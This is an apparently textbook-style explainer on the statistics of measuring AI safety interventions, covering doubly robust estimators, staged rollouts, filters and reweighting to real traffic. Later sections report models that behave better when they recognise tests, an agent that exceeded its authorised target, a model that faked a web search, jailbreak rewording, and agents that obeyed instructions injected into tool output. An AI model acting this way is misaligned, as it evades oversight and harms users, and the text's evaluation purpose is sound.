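Let A be 1 if the protected model handled a conversation and 0 if the unprotected model did, and let Y be the harm label of the response the user received. Let X be what the developer knew beforehand, such as the date, the user's country and the first message. The developer now needs three auxiliary models: the propensity e(X), which is the chance that such a conversation got the protected model, and g0(X) and g1(X), the expected harm rates of the unprotected and protected models on such conversations. Each conversation contributes

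g0(X) − g1(X) + (1 − A)(Y − g0(X))/(1 − e(X)) − A(Y − g1(X))/e(X),

and the average contribution is the estimated benefit. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, give this formula with the opposite sign, and cross-fit all three models. As before, the standard error is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by √N.

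If e = 0.25, g0 = 0.30 and g1 = 0.10, a harmful response from the protected model contributes 0.20 − 0.90/0.25 = −3.4. The prediction error, 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, is multiplied by four because only a quarter of such conversations got the protected model.

When raters label only a random share p of the responses, the developer can apply the same correction as before by replacing Y with f + (R/p)(Y − f), where f is the judge's prediction for the response that the user received.

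Observing only one response per conversation makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 0.0110 if the harm rates are those of the example, 4,000 conversations are split evenly between the models, every response is labelled, and g0 and g1 are constants. The paired test had a standard error of 0.0063, and matching it would take about 12,200 conversations. If raters label only a random 800 of the 4,000 responses and f is the raw judge label, the standard error is about 0.020, compared with 0.014 for the same judge and 800 labels on paired prompts.

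The estimate equals the benefit only if X accounts for every link between assignment and risk. Among conversations with the same X, those that got the protected model must have been as dangerous, on average, as those that did not. Every kind of conversation must also have had a real chance of getting either version (overlap), and the version used in one conversation must not affect the outcome of another. Kennedy points out that the statistical theory holds for the quantity in the formula whether or not such causal assumptions are true. An interval can therefore have 95% coverage for a number that is not the benefit.

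### Randomised rollouts

If a random number decides who gets the protected model, the developer knows the propensity exactly, and nothing about a user can influence the assignment. As with a known labelling probability, poor choices of g0 and g1 then widen the interval without shifting it.

Background variables can still add precision, as Chernozhukov and colleagues note for randomised trials in general. If g0 and g1 each explained 30% of the variation in harm labels, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error above would fall from 0.0110 to 0.0094. Background variables can't add as much precision as a good judge does in a paired test, because each deployment record has the text of a response from only one of the two models.

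Some users in the protected group may find a way to switch back to the unprotected model. The developer should still count them in the protected group, since they may be the ones looking for harmful answers. The estimate then measures the benefit of assigning users to the protected model, which is usually what a release decision depends on.

### Staged releases

In a staged release, the protected model might go first to volunteers, then to paying customers, then to everyone. Nobody randomized this order, so the developer has to estimate the propensity and defend the claim that X captures every reason for the order.

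Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example of such a defence. They estimate how much access to a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, adds to people's savings. Employers did not offer the plans at random, so they rely on earlier economists' argument that when the plans were new, people chose jobs for the income and not for the plan, which made access as good as random among people with similar incomes and jobs. A developer who released a model by region and subscription type, and recorded both, can make a similar argument, but one who let customers opt in probably can't, because customers who want fewer restrictions will stay with the old model.

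The date belongs in X too. Suppose 10% of conversations use the protected model in the first week and 90% in the second, with equal traffic, and that a new jailbreak raises both models' harm rates by 10 points in the second week. The benefit is 11 points in each week. Pooled over both weeks, the unprotected model's harm rate is 21% and the protected model's is 18%, a difference of 3 points. Comparing the models within each week fixes this, but only if both are running. If the developer has January's logs from the old model and March's from the new one, the date determines the model, and the developer has to assume that requests did not change in between.

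Even with the right variables, the fitted models will be somewhat wrong. The error in the protected model's estimated harm rate is the average of

(e/ê − 1) × (g1 − ĝ1),

where the hats mark the fitted models, and the unprotected rate has a matching term with 1 − e. Suppose half the users are heavy users with a propensity of 0.55, the other half have 0.45, and the developer uses 0.50 for everyone. Suppose also that the unprotected model's harm rate is 0.30 for heavy users and 0.10 for the others, while ĝ0 is 0.20 for all. The two errors are 0.05 and 0.10. Their product is 0.005, and dividing by the propensity of 0.50 doubles it, so the unprotected rate comes out 0.010 too low. If the training removes 55% of harm in both groups, the protected rate comes out 0.0045 too high. The estimated benefit is about 0.096 instead of 0.110.

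With about 2,900 labelled conversations, the standard error is 0.013, so a bias of this size cuts the coverage of a 95% interval to about 80%. This is an unfavourable case because the errors in the propensity and outcome models are perfectly correlated. Heavy users are both more likely to have the new model and riskier than the fitted models assume. If the correlation were one third, the bias would be about 0.005 and coverage would be 93%, but coverage would fall below 80% with ten times as many conversations. Recording heavy use and including it correctly in either the propensity model or the outcome models would remove the bias.

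Errors of 0.05 in a propensity are realistic. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used cross-fitting to estimate the propensities of a deployed assistant's choices of tool and style from its logs. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools, though the logs covered only 23 sessions. In a stage that reaches 10% of users, an error of 0.05 is half the propensity, and it biases the protected model's rate five times as much as it would in a stage that reaches 50%.

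### When both auxiliary models are wrong

Double robustness protects the estimate if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, studied the case where both are wrong. They repeated a simulation by Kang and Schafer in which the true mean is 210, some outcomes are missing, and the analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables that matter. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 cases each, with both models wrong.

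| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 1.7 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Weighting only | 11.1 | 2.6 | 100% |
| Doubly robust | 77.6 | 5.3 | 71% |
| Doubly robust, clipped | 1.7 | 1.2 | 86% |

The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the simpler estimators it combines. Its median error was far smaller than its root mean squared error, so a minority of samples must have produced very large errors, probably because a few cases had tiny estimated propensities. Increasing the sample size from 200 cases to 1,000 worsened the average bias from −6.4 to −13.5 and lowered coverage from 92% to 71%.

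Testa and colleagues propose clipping the correction so that the estimate stays between the outcome-only and weighting-only estimates. Its error therefore can't exceed the larger of those two estimates' errors. Clipping prevents the extreme errors, but its confidence intervals have been proven valid only when both models are right, and their 86% coverage is still too low.

Harm labels are 0 or 1, so an outcome model's errors cannot be as large as in this simulation, but the weights can be just as extreme. A developer with a staged release should compute all three estimates and look for small propensities if the estimates differ. In the savings study, Chernozhukov and colleagues trimmed estimated propensities at 0.01 and 0.99.

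None of this corrects for a reason for assignment that the developer did not record. Kennedy gives bounds for that case. Suppose that among conversations with the same X, those that got a given version and those that did not would differ in harm rate under that version by at most δ. If this holds for both versions, the true benefit is within δ of the estimate. If the developer thinks unrecorded reasons could make this difference as large as 3 percentage points, an estimate of 0.11 becomes a range of 0.08 to 0.14, before allowing for sampling error. More records reduce the sampling error but do not narrow this range.

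### Filters that follow a fixed rule

A filter that blocks every request scoring above a threshold gives flagged requests a propensity of 1 and all others a propensity of 0. The records then contain no unfiltered responses to flagged requests, so there are no data on those responses for fitting the outcome model or calculating the correction term. Any estimate of the average effect therefore relies on extrapolation. Requests just below the threshold may resemble those just above it, but they provide little information about the highest-scoring requests, where most of the benefit may lie.

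The developer can avoid the problem by recording what would have happened. In a shadow deployment, a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a shadow deployment to measure how often a safety classifier flagged production traffic. The rate was 0.05%, down from 0.38% for an earlier system.

The same arrangement can also measure the filter's benefit, which is different from its flag rate. On unflagged requests, the filter changes nothing, so D is 0. On flagged requests, Y1 is 0 because the user receives no answer, and Y0 is the label of the answer the user would have received. Suppose the filter flags 500 of a million requests and raters find that 300 of the withheld answers were harmful. The benefit is 3 harmful responses prevented per 10,000 requests, with an interval of about 2.7 to 3.3 if the requests are independent. This measurement doesn't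 require anyone to receive a harmful answer. The developer can save the blocked text for raters if the filter acts on finished responses, or generate the missing responses offline if it acts earlier.

This calculation assumes that a blocked user does nothing different afterwards.

### When blocking one request changes the next

Blocked users often try again. Suppose that, without a filter, certain users always get a harmful answer on their first attempt. The filter stops 70% of attempts, and these users try up to three times. With the filter on throughout, 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of them succeed, so the filter prevents harm for 34 in 100 of these users.

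Now suppose the developer randomises by request, so each attempt has a 50% chance of being filtered. All unfiltered attempts and 30% of filtered ones produce harmful answers. The apparent benefit is 70 percentage points, about twice the share of users whom the filter would protect from getting a harmful answer. A blocked user's next attempt may be unfiltered, and 96% of users in this experiment eventually get a harmful answer. Statisticians call such effects of one case on another interference.

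Randomising by user keeps all of a person's attempts under one version. The outcome also has to become whether the user received a harmful answer within a fixed period, because the filter raises the number of attempts. Counting harmful answers per request would still give an estimate of 70 points. Each user is now one case, and the standard error comes from the variation between users, as with any other cluster.

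Records in which the version changed from request to request contain little information about permanent use of one version. If each request has a 0.5 probability of going to the protected model, only one user in 1,024 gets that model ten times in a row. The health-coaching study evaluates its assistant one turn at a time because of this kind of problem, and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value. Randomising by user also has limits, since people share jailbreaks and open second accounts. If sharing is common within companies or schools, the developer can randomise whole organisations, though this leaves fewer independent cases.

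### Reweighting old responses to stand for a new model

A developer with only the old model's logs can try to estimate the new model's harm rate without generating responses from it. Importance sampling weights each logged response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and the weighted average of the old harm labels is the estimate. The "treatment" here is an entire response, so overlap requires the old model to sometimes write what the new model would write.

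Landesberg and Narayan tried this in the Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, using the base model's responses to estimate the quality of the four other systems. They measured how often each method put a pair of systems in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Raw weights were right 38% of the time, and weights smoothed to vary less were right 47% of the time. Generating new responses and using calibrated judge scores was right 94.4% of the time.

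The failure was hard to detect with the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size. This is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it equals the number of cases when all weights are equal. The table gives it as a share of the 4,961 prompts.

| System that the old responses stand for | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Old responses typical of this system | Inflation of the standard error |
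|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, another random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Same model, changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 times |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 times |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size for the three changed systems from about 30 prompts to more than 4,000 but did not improve the ranking much. When the effective sample size is 95% of the actual sample size, the weights vary by only about 22% around their average. With weights this similar, the weighted average is close to the old model's average, whichever system it is supposed to represent.

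The fourth column measures missing coverage. Landesberg and Narayan call a response typical of a system if the system gives it a higher probability per token than it gives the least probable 10% of its own responses. They advise against relying on logs when fewer than 70% of the logged responses are typical of the new system, and only the copy with another seed met this threshold. The threshold is a useful warning, but low coverage explains only part of the loss. In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, coverage of 19% accounts for a factor of about two, so most of the inflation of 24 to 61 times comes from the other factor, which measures how differently the two models spread their probability over the typical responses.

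The probabilities were also unreliable. The copy was the same model with the same instructions, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100% before smoothing, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan cannot fully separate this problem from poor coverage. A developer with access to the weights of both models may compute better probabilities, but the records would still lack responses the old model never wrote. Safety training makes coverage especially poor on the requests that matter, because the new model refuses requests that the old one answered.

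Doubly robust estimation combined the fresh responses with a weighted correction from the logs. It ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly with smoothed weights and 79% with raw ones, neither of which improved on using the fresh responses alone. Reweighting remains reasonable for short outputs, nearly identical models or a choice among a few tools. For long responses, the overlap between what the old and new models write disappears quickly. If each token from the old model had a 99% chance of being one the new model would typically write, only 13% of 200-token responses would consist entirely of such tokens.

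In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) match labelled responses from the old model to unlabelled responses from the new one by similarity of meaning, and use the matches to correct a judge's predictions. They report that this method, which doesn't use probabilities, beat the alternatives they tested. It assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses. But it still requires running the new model, and raters can then label a random sample of the new responses, which makes that assumption unnecessary.

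### When to rerun the models

If both models still exist and the harm lies in the text of the response, the developer should rerun them on prompts from the records. The developer takes a random sample of conversations, cuts each one off before the response, and has both models answer. Every case again has both Y0 and Y1, so it no longer matters why a user got one version rather than the other. Labelling 400 pairs and using a judge gives about the same standard error as labelling 2,900 conversations from a staged release.

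OpenAI does something close to this before releases. Its *Deployment Simulation* describes replacing the old model's reply in recent conversations with one from the candidate model, then estimating how often undesired behaviour will occur. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, finds that the method generally outperforms traditional evaluations. In tests with GPT-5 models, it predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting a trend is easier than estimating its size, so this figure does not measure the coverage of confidence intervals.

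A rerun produces only one new response. The earlier turns still contain the old model's answers, and the user's reply to the new response is missing, so the developer cannot tell from a rerun whether a blocked user gives up or tries again. The developer needs a rollout randomised by user to measure that.

Some outcomes depend on the user as well as the text, such as whether the person reports the answer as harmful. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that, for such outcomes in single-round use, rerunning the models and conducting a small randomised experiment are together enough for a valid comparison. The reruns show what each model writes, and the experiment shows how users judge it. Logs in which users chose their own model are not needed, but they can reduce the error.

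They tested this with simulated logs and experiments on 48 news articles summarised by 20 models, and measured the quality lost by using the model each method chose. With 20 randomised labels and 2,000 logged ones, the loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the logs. With 200 randomised labels, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

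## When the test prompts do not represent real use

Cross-fitting and random labelling make the developer's interval for the benefit, 0.081 to 0.133, valid only for the population from which the 4,000 prompts came. That may not be the population of interest. Safety tests often over-represent dangerous requests, because raters would find little harm in a random sample of everyday traffic.

Suppose half of the 4,000 prompts are adversarial, meaning that their writers were trying to get a harmful response, and half are ordinary. The benefit is 0.20 on the adversarial prompts and 0.014 on the ordinary ones, which averages 0.107. If only 2% of real requests are adversarial, the benefit in real use is

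0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.014 = 0.018,

about a sixth of the test's figure. More prompts in the same half-and-half mix would only narrow the interval around 0.107.

The smaller number counts every harmful response equally, so it may not be the right one either. In 10,000 real requests, the training prevents about 137 harmful responses to ordinary requests and 40 to adversarial ones. If a harmful response to an adversarial request does ten times as much damage, the adversarial requests account for 74% of the benefit instead of 23%. If it does 49 times as much damage, the half-and-half test gives the two kinds of request the right relative weight. Severity weights are value judgements, so the developer should choose them before seeing the results and report the benefit under more than one set.

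### Reweighting to a target population

The density ratio of a kind of prompt is its share of real use divided by its share of the test. It is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 for adversarial prompts and 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for ordinary ones. Multiplying each test prompt's D by its density ratio before averaging changes the average from 0.107, the value for the test, to 0.018, the value for real use.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, here to 52% of the 4,000 prompts. If all prompts were equally noisy, the standard error would rise by 39%. In the example, the ordinary prompts are less noisy, but their benefit is also much smaller. About 200 of the 400 prompts labelled by raters are ordinary. If the two models' labels differ on 2.4% of ordinary prompts, they differ on only about five of these. The raters' labels alone give a reweighted interval of roughly −0.003 to 0.039, which includes zero,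 although the same labels showed a clear benefit for the test's own mix. If raters labelled all 4,000 prompts, the interval would be 0.011 to 0.024.

Real requests do not fall into just two kinds, so the developer usually has to estimate the density ratio from the text. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish real requests from test prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability c of being a real request, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c).

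The developer can then combine the weights with a prediction, as AIPW does. Both models answer a sample of real requests, the judge labels the responses, and f predicts D for each request. With ω as the density ratio,

estimate = average f over the real requests + (1/N) Σ ω(R/p)(D − f),

where the sum runs over the N test prompts. Statisticians call this a transport estimator, because it carries a result from one population to another. Raters read only responses to test prompts, which helps if privacy rules keep them away from real conversations. If they may read some real conversations, labelling a random sample of those is better, because AIPW then applies directly and needs no density ratio.

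The transport estimator is doubly robust. With m as the expected D for a prompt and hats marking estimates, its bias is the average over the test prompts of

(ω̂ − ω) × (m − f).

Suppose the developer believes that 5% of real use is adversarial when the true share is 2%. Weighting alone would give an estimate of 0.023, when the true benefit is 0.018. Suppose also that f is correct on ordinary prompts but is 0.25 on adversarial ones, where the true benefit is 0.20. The transport estimate is then 0.016, an error of 0.0015, compared with 0.0056 for weighting alone.

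Random labelling no longer makes this bias zero, because the developer chose the labelling probability but not ω. The interval has the right coverage only if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, the same condition as for staged releases. A better design is to draw the test prompts from real traffic with unequal but recorded probabilities, for example one in ten of the requests that a filter flags and one in a thousand of the rest, because the weights are then known exactly.

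The analyst must also assume that the benefit for a given kind of prompt is the same in the test as in real use. Describing the prompts in more detail makes this assumption more plausible but also makes the weights more extreme. Martin, Díaz and Santacatterina (2026), in *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects*, address the same trade-off in medical trials, where doctors want to apply a result to patients unlike those in the trial. They prove that if the analyst knows which characteristics change the treatment's effect, weighting only on those that also differ between the populations can reduce the variance. They expect this to help in most applications but note exceptions.

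In the developer's case, suppose 90% of the test prompts are in English but only 50% of real requests are, for adversarial and ordinary prompts alike. Weighting on language as well as intent would reduce the effective sample size from 52% to 19% of the number of test prompts. The developer can safely leave language out of the weights if the benefit does not depend on it. Otherwise, the omission biases the estimate, and the test has few prompts in other languages with which to check whether the benefit depends on language.

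### When the raters are unrepresentative too

A harm rate also depends on whose judgement counts as the reference. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies tests in which both the raters and the rated responses differ from those of real use, and in which some raters drop out. For example, if raters avoid upsetting responses, the responses that matter most for safety get fewer labels.

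Their estimator has the form above, with a weight that corrects for the mix of raters and responses and for the chance that a rater finishes the task. To improve f, they ask a language model to rate each response as a person with stated characteristics would, and use these "persona" ratings as an input. They cross-fit both auxiliary models.

The experiments used fully synthetic data and conversations from two datasets. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from PRISM, with helpfulness ratings from GPT-5 instead of humans, and 300 from DICES, each with 25 human ratings of harm. In PRISM, the labelled conversations were about controversial topics and the target conversations were unguided. In DICES, the labelled conversations contained one type of harm and the target conversations contained several. The researchers varied the size of the mismatch, the dropout rate and the quality of the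 persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the settings.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
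| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

("Human ratings" in the PRISM column are GPT-5's.)

PPI++ failed because it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the target. The two doubly robust versions differ only in how they get the weights. The weaker one estimates the density ratio and the completion probability separately and divides one by the other, which magnifies errors when the probability is small. The stronger one searches directly for the weights w that minimise

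average of w² over the labelled data − 2 × average of w over the target data,

where unfinished ratings count as zero in the first average. The true weights minimise this expression in large samples, so the method never has to divide one estimate by another.

Coverage of 86% on DICES, the only one of the three datasets with real human ratings, is still well short of 95%. The estimator also needed good persona ratings. On PRISM and DICES, its coverage was adequate when those ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the reference ratings. When Guerdan and colleagues used real language models as personas on DICES, the correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and the better models gave better coverage. They also created the mismatch themselves from recorded characteristics, whereas a developer does not know whether recorded characteristics explain all the differences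 between the raters and the public.

### Kinds of prompt that the test lacks

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that appears in real use but never in the test, because there is no result to weight. Public safety benchmarks may have large gaps of this sort. *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026) reports that when a language model reworded the requests in two of them to remove openly sinister phrasing, the average harm rate rose from about 5% to 87% on one and from about 14% to 80% on the other.

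The most direct remedy is to draw the test prompts from real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to simulate deployments. For the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, although they were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

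Even this sample left out business customers, API use and conversations with file attachments. It was also unlikely to include very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. When the researchers separated the sources of error, they found that the largest misses came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, rather than from the prompts. With a perfect copy of the environment, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A developer who samples real prompts therefore also has to reproduce the tools and settings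 around them.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to such traffic. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A public sample of ordinary conversations can indicate roughly how common a failure is, although the comparison covered only OpenAI's models.

### Users who change tactics

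An intervention can also change what people ask. Let P0 be the population of requests that the unprotected model would receive and P1 the population that the protected model would receive. The reduction in harm that the public experiences is

average of Y0 over P0 − average of Y1 over P1,

which equals the benefit on the old requests minus the rise in the protected model's harm rate when the requests change from P0 to P1. A test on old requests measures only the first part.

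Suppose the unprotected model's harm rate on adversarial requests is 0.35 and the protected model's is 0.15, so the measured benefit is 0.20. The protected model responds harmfully to 12% of blunt requests and 42% of disguised ones, and 10% of the test requests are disguised. After release, people learn that disguise works, and half of adversarial requests are now disguised. The protected model's harm rate rises to 0.27, and if the unprotected model's rate stays at 0.35, the benefit falls to 0.08. The test's confidence interval could still have been valid for the original mix of requests.

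Golchin also shows how large such a change could be. Letting the language model revise its failed requests a few times raised the success rate to between 90% and 98%. But an automated attacker's success rate does not indicate how many users would make that effort or how fast a trick would spread among them.

The way people use a model also changes for reasons unrelated to the intervention. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends updating estimates of a safeguard's effectiveness from production records as they arrive. A developer can detect a rising harm rate this way, but cannot tell how the unprotected model would have behaved without a comparison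 group. To estimate this, the developer can keep a small random group of users on the old model, if it is safe enough to keep running, until the other users have had time to adapt to the new one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In the developer's example, the protected model's harm rate of 0.09 could be the average of 0.05 on the half of the prompts it recognises as tests and 0.13 on the other half. If recognition is unrelated to how dangerous a prompt is, and the model never mistakes a real request for a test, its harm rate on real requests of the same kind is 0.13. The benefit is then 0.07 instead of 0.11, provided the unprotected model behaves the same way in both settings. Safety training could make recognition more common, so subtracting one model's harm rate from the other's may not remove the error.

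Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The chance that a model scored a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model in each proprietary family scored highest. *EvalDetectBench* treats the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test. The share of responses in which a model mentions being tested is a lower limit, since a model can notice without mentioning it.

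Company reports use the second kind of measure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's November system card describes more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in tests and deployment traffic, except on jailbreak tests, where the rate is higher. This is partly because the definition counts remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may be useful for the model to make.

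Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1% between the two settings, and a 2026 study in which mentioning the test had limited effect. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of recognition shifted its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The size of the effect probably depends on the model, so an average from older models may not apply to a new one.

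Even a large before-and-after difference on a test may not hold in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test OpenAI built after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be read alongside the findings on whether the model recognises tests.

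A developer could in principle give more weight to the test conversations that look most real, but this would greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If 98.9% of 4,000 test conversations were classified as tests and the developer reweighted them to match the 5.4% rate, nearly all the weight would fall on about 44 conversations, and the effective sample size would be 49. Replacing the last response in real conversations worked much better, and the rate at which they were recognised as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate on all three of the paper's measures.

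### What the developer can still claim

The simplest honest option is to limit the claim to the prompts tested. On a half-and-half mix of adversarial and ordinary prompts, the training reduced the harm rate by 0.107, with an interval of 0.081 to 0.133. This claim needs no assumption about real use, but it doesn't much help someone decide whether the training is worth its cost.

If the developer knows roughly how much real use the test misses, bounds are available. Suppose 10% of real requests are of kinds absent from the test, and the benefit on the other 90% is 0.018. The average of D on the missing 10% could be anything from −1 to 1, so the overall benefit lies between

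0.9 × 0.018 − 0.1 = −0.084 and 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.116.

Without further assumptions, the missing share must be below about 1.7% for the developer to be sure that the training helps. The benefit cannot exceed the unprotected model's harm rate, which raters can measure from that model's logs. If that rate is 5% on the missing requests, and the developer assumes that the training does not increase harm there, the range narrows to 0.016 to 0.021. Adding the sampling error for the other 90% of requests, with all 4,000 prompts labelled, widens it to 0.010 to 0.027. Only the lower end depends on the developer's assumption, since the upper end comes from data.

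The missing share also has to be estimated. If a reviewer reads 300 random real requests and finds every one similar to something in the test, the 95% upper limit on the missing share is about 1%.

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result using several plausible values for a doubtful number. If a is the adversarial share of real use, the benefit is 0.014 + 0.186a. The benefit is 0.015 when the share is 0.5%, 0.018 at 2% and 0.023 at 5%, so uncertainty about the share matters less here than sampling error. The benefit would reach 0.05 only if adversarial requests made up 19% of real use. The developer should vary the benefits in the same way. If the training works only half as well on real attackers as on the test's adversarial prompts, the benefit at 2% falls to 0.016.

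In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov draws on experience in particle physics to recommend reporting errors from the design of an experiment separately from sampling error. Seryakov tested whether an opponent's name affected how a language model bet at poker. The results suggested a bias by sex when the test used two names, and a bias towards particular names when it used ten. Changing the temperature changed which names those were. A researcher can vary each such choice and report how far the result moves, or state that the conclusion holds only under that choice. Seryakov also suggests combining several such errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that they are independent. That assumption is doubtful for prompts, because adversarial use and disguised requests are likely to rise together.

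The last option is to estimate the worst case instead of the average. For any mix of the tested kinds of request, the benefit is at least the smallest benefit for any one kind, which is 0.014 in the example. This bound doesn't require knowing the mix, but if the old model already refused one kind of request, the benefit for that kind would be zero and any intervention would look worthless. The protected model's highest harm rate over all kinds is usually more informative. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates overstates the true highest rate, so the intervals need a correction. With 20 kinds, the simplest correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 3.02 in every interval.

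### Why keep an unrepresentative benchmark?

With a fixed set of hard prompts, a developer can detect differences between models using few labels. In the example, the models' labels differ on about 32% of adversarial prompts and 2.4% of ordinary ones. To detect the benefit with 80% probability, the developer needs about 54 labelled adversarial prompts or about 950 ordinary ones. Keeping the prompts and scoring fixed also means a change in the score comes from the models or from chance, not from a new mix of requests.

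The mix of prompts may not matter when choosing between two interventions. If one is better on every kind of prompt, it is better under every mix of those kinds. The ranking can reverse only when each is better on some kind of prompt. Suppose a second intervention has a benefit of 0.15 on adversarial prompts and 0.03 on ordinary ones. Its benefit is smaller than the first's on the half-and-half test (0.090 versus 0.107) but larger when 2% of requests are adversarial (0.032 versus 0.018), and it stays larger until the adversarial share reaches 24%. A developer who reports the benefit for each kind of prompt separately lets readers apply their own mix.

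Scores on different fixed benchmarks also tend to be correlated. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' scores from ten of their other scores, using relationships learned from older models. For eight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was between 0.9% and 5.1%. One benchmark's ranking therefore often helps to predict another's, but this provides little evidence about harm in real conversations.

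OpenAI tested that link in its forecasting study, using a benchmark of challenging prompts taken from real requests that had previously drawn bad responses. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the benchmark predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for simulated deployments. OpenAI still reports a safety gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests, some taken from real traffic and others written by human attackers. These results help show how the models handle determined misuse, which may cause the most severe harms, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often ordinary users will get a harmful response.

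## Judging a published estimate and reporting one's own

A reader can judge someone else's estimate by following the same steps, identifying the target quantity, the independent unit, the source of the labels, any selection and the population, and then checking which of these the interval accounts for. Three studies from 2026 report intervals for a safety intervention and give enough detail to do this.

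### Three interventions and their results

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained open models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. For one test, they replaced the dangerous words in 200 English requests from the HarmBench benchmark with slots, translated the resulting templates into 59 other languages and filled the slots in several ways. Each request produced roughly 870 test prompts. A judge labelled the responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harm rate fell from 15.9% (95% interval 13.8 to 18.1) to 2.0% (1.6 to 2.4).

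In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and shifted their internal activations away from a direction associated with unsafe tool calls, such as a call that screens out job applicants from public schools. They tested each version of a model on 40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds, for a total of 800 responses per version. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of unsafe calls fell from 48% to 13%, a paired reduction of 35.2 percentage points (23.2 to 46.5). In Ministral 3 8B, the reduction was 6.0 points (1.0 to 10.8).

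Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that looks for tool calls driven by outside text instead of the user's request. An agent attempted 14 tasks, five times each with the guardrail and five times without. When a tool's output contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, the agent carried out the unauthorised action in 17 of 70 runs without the guardrail and 2 of 70 with it, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (4.3 to 42.9).

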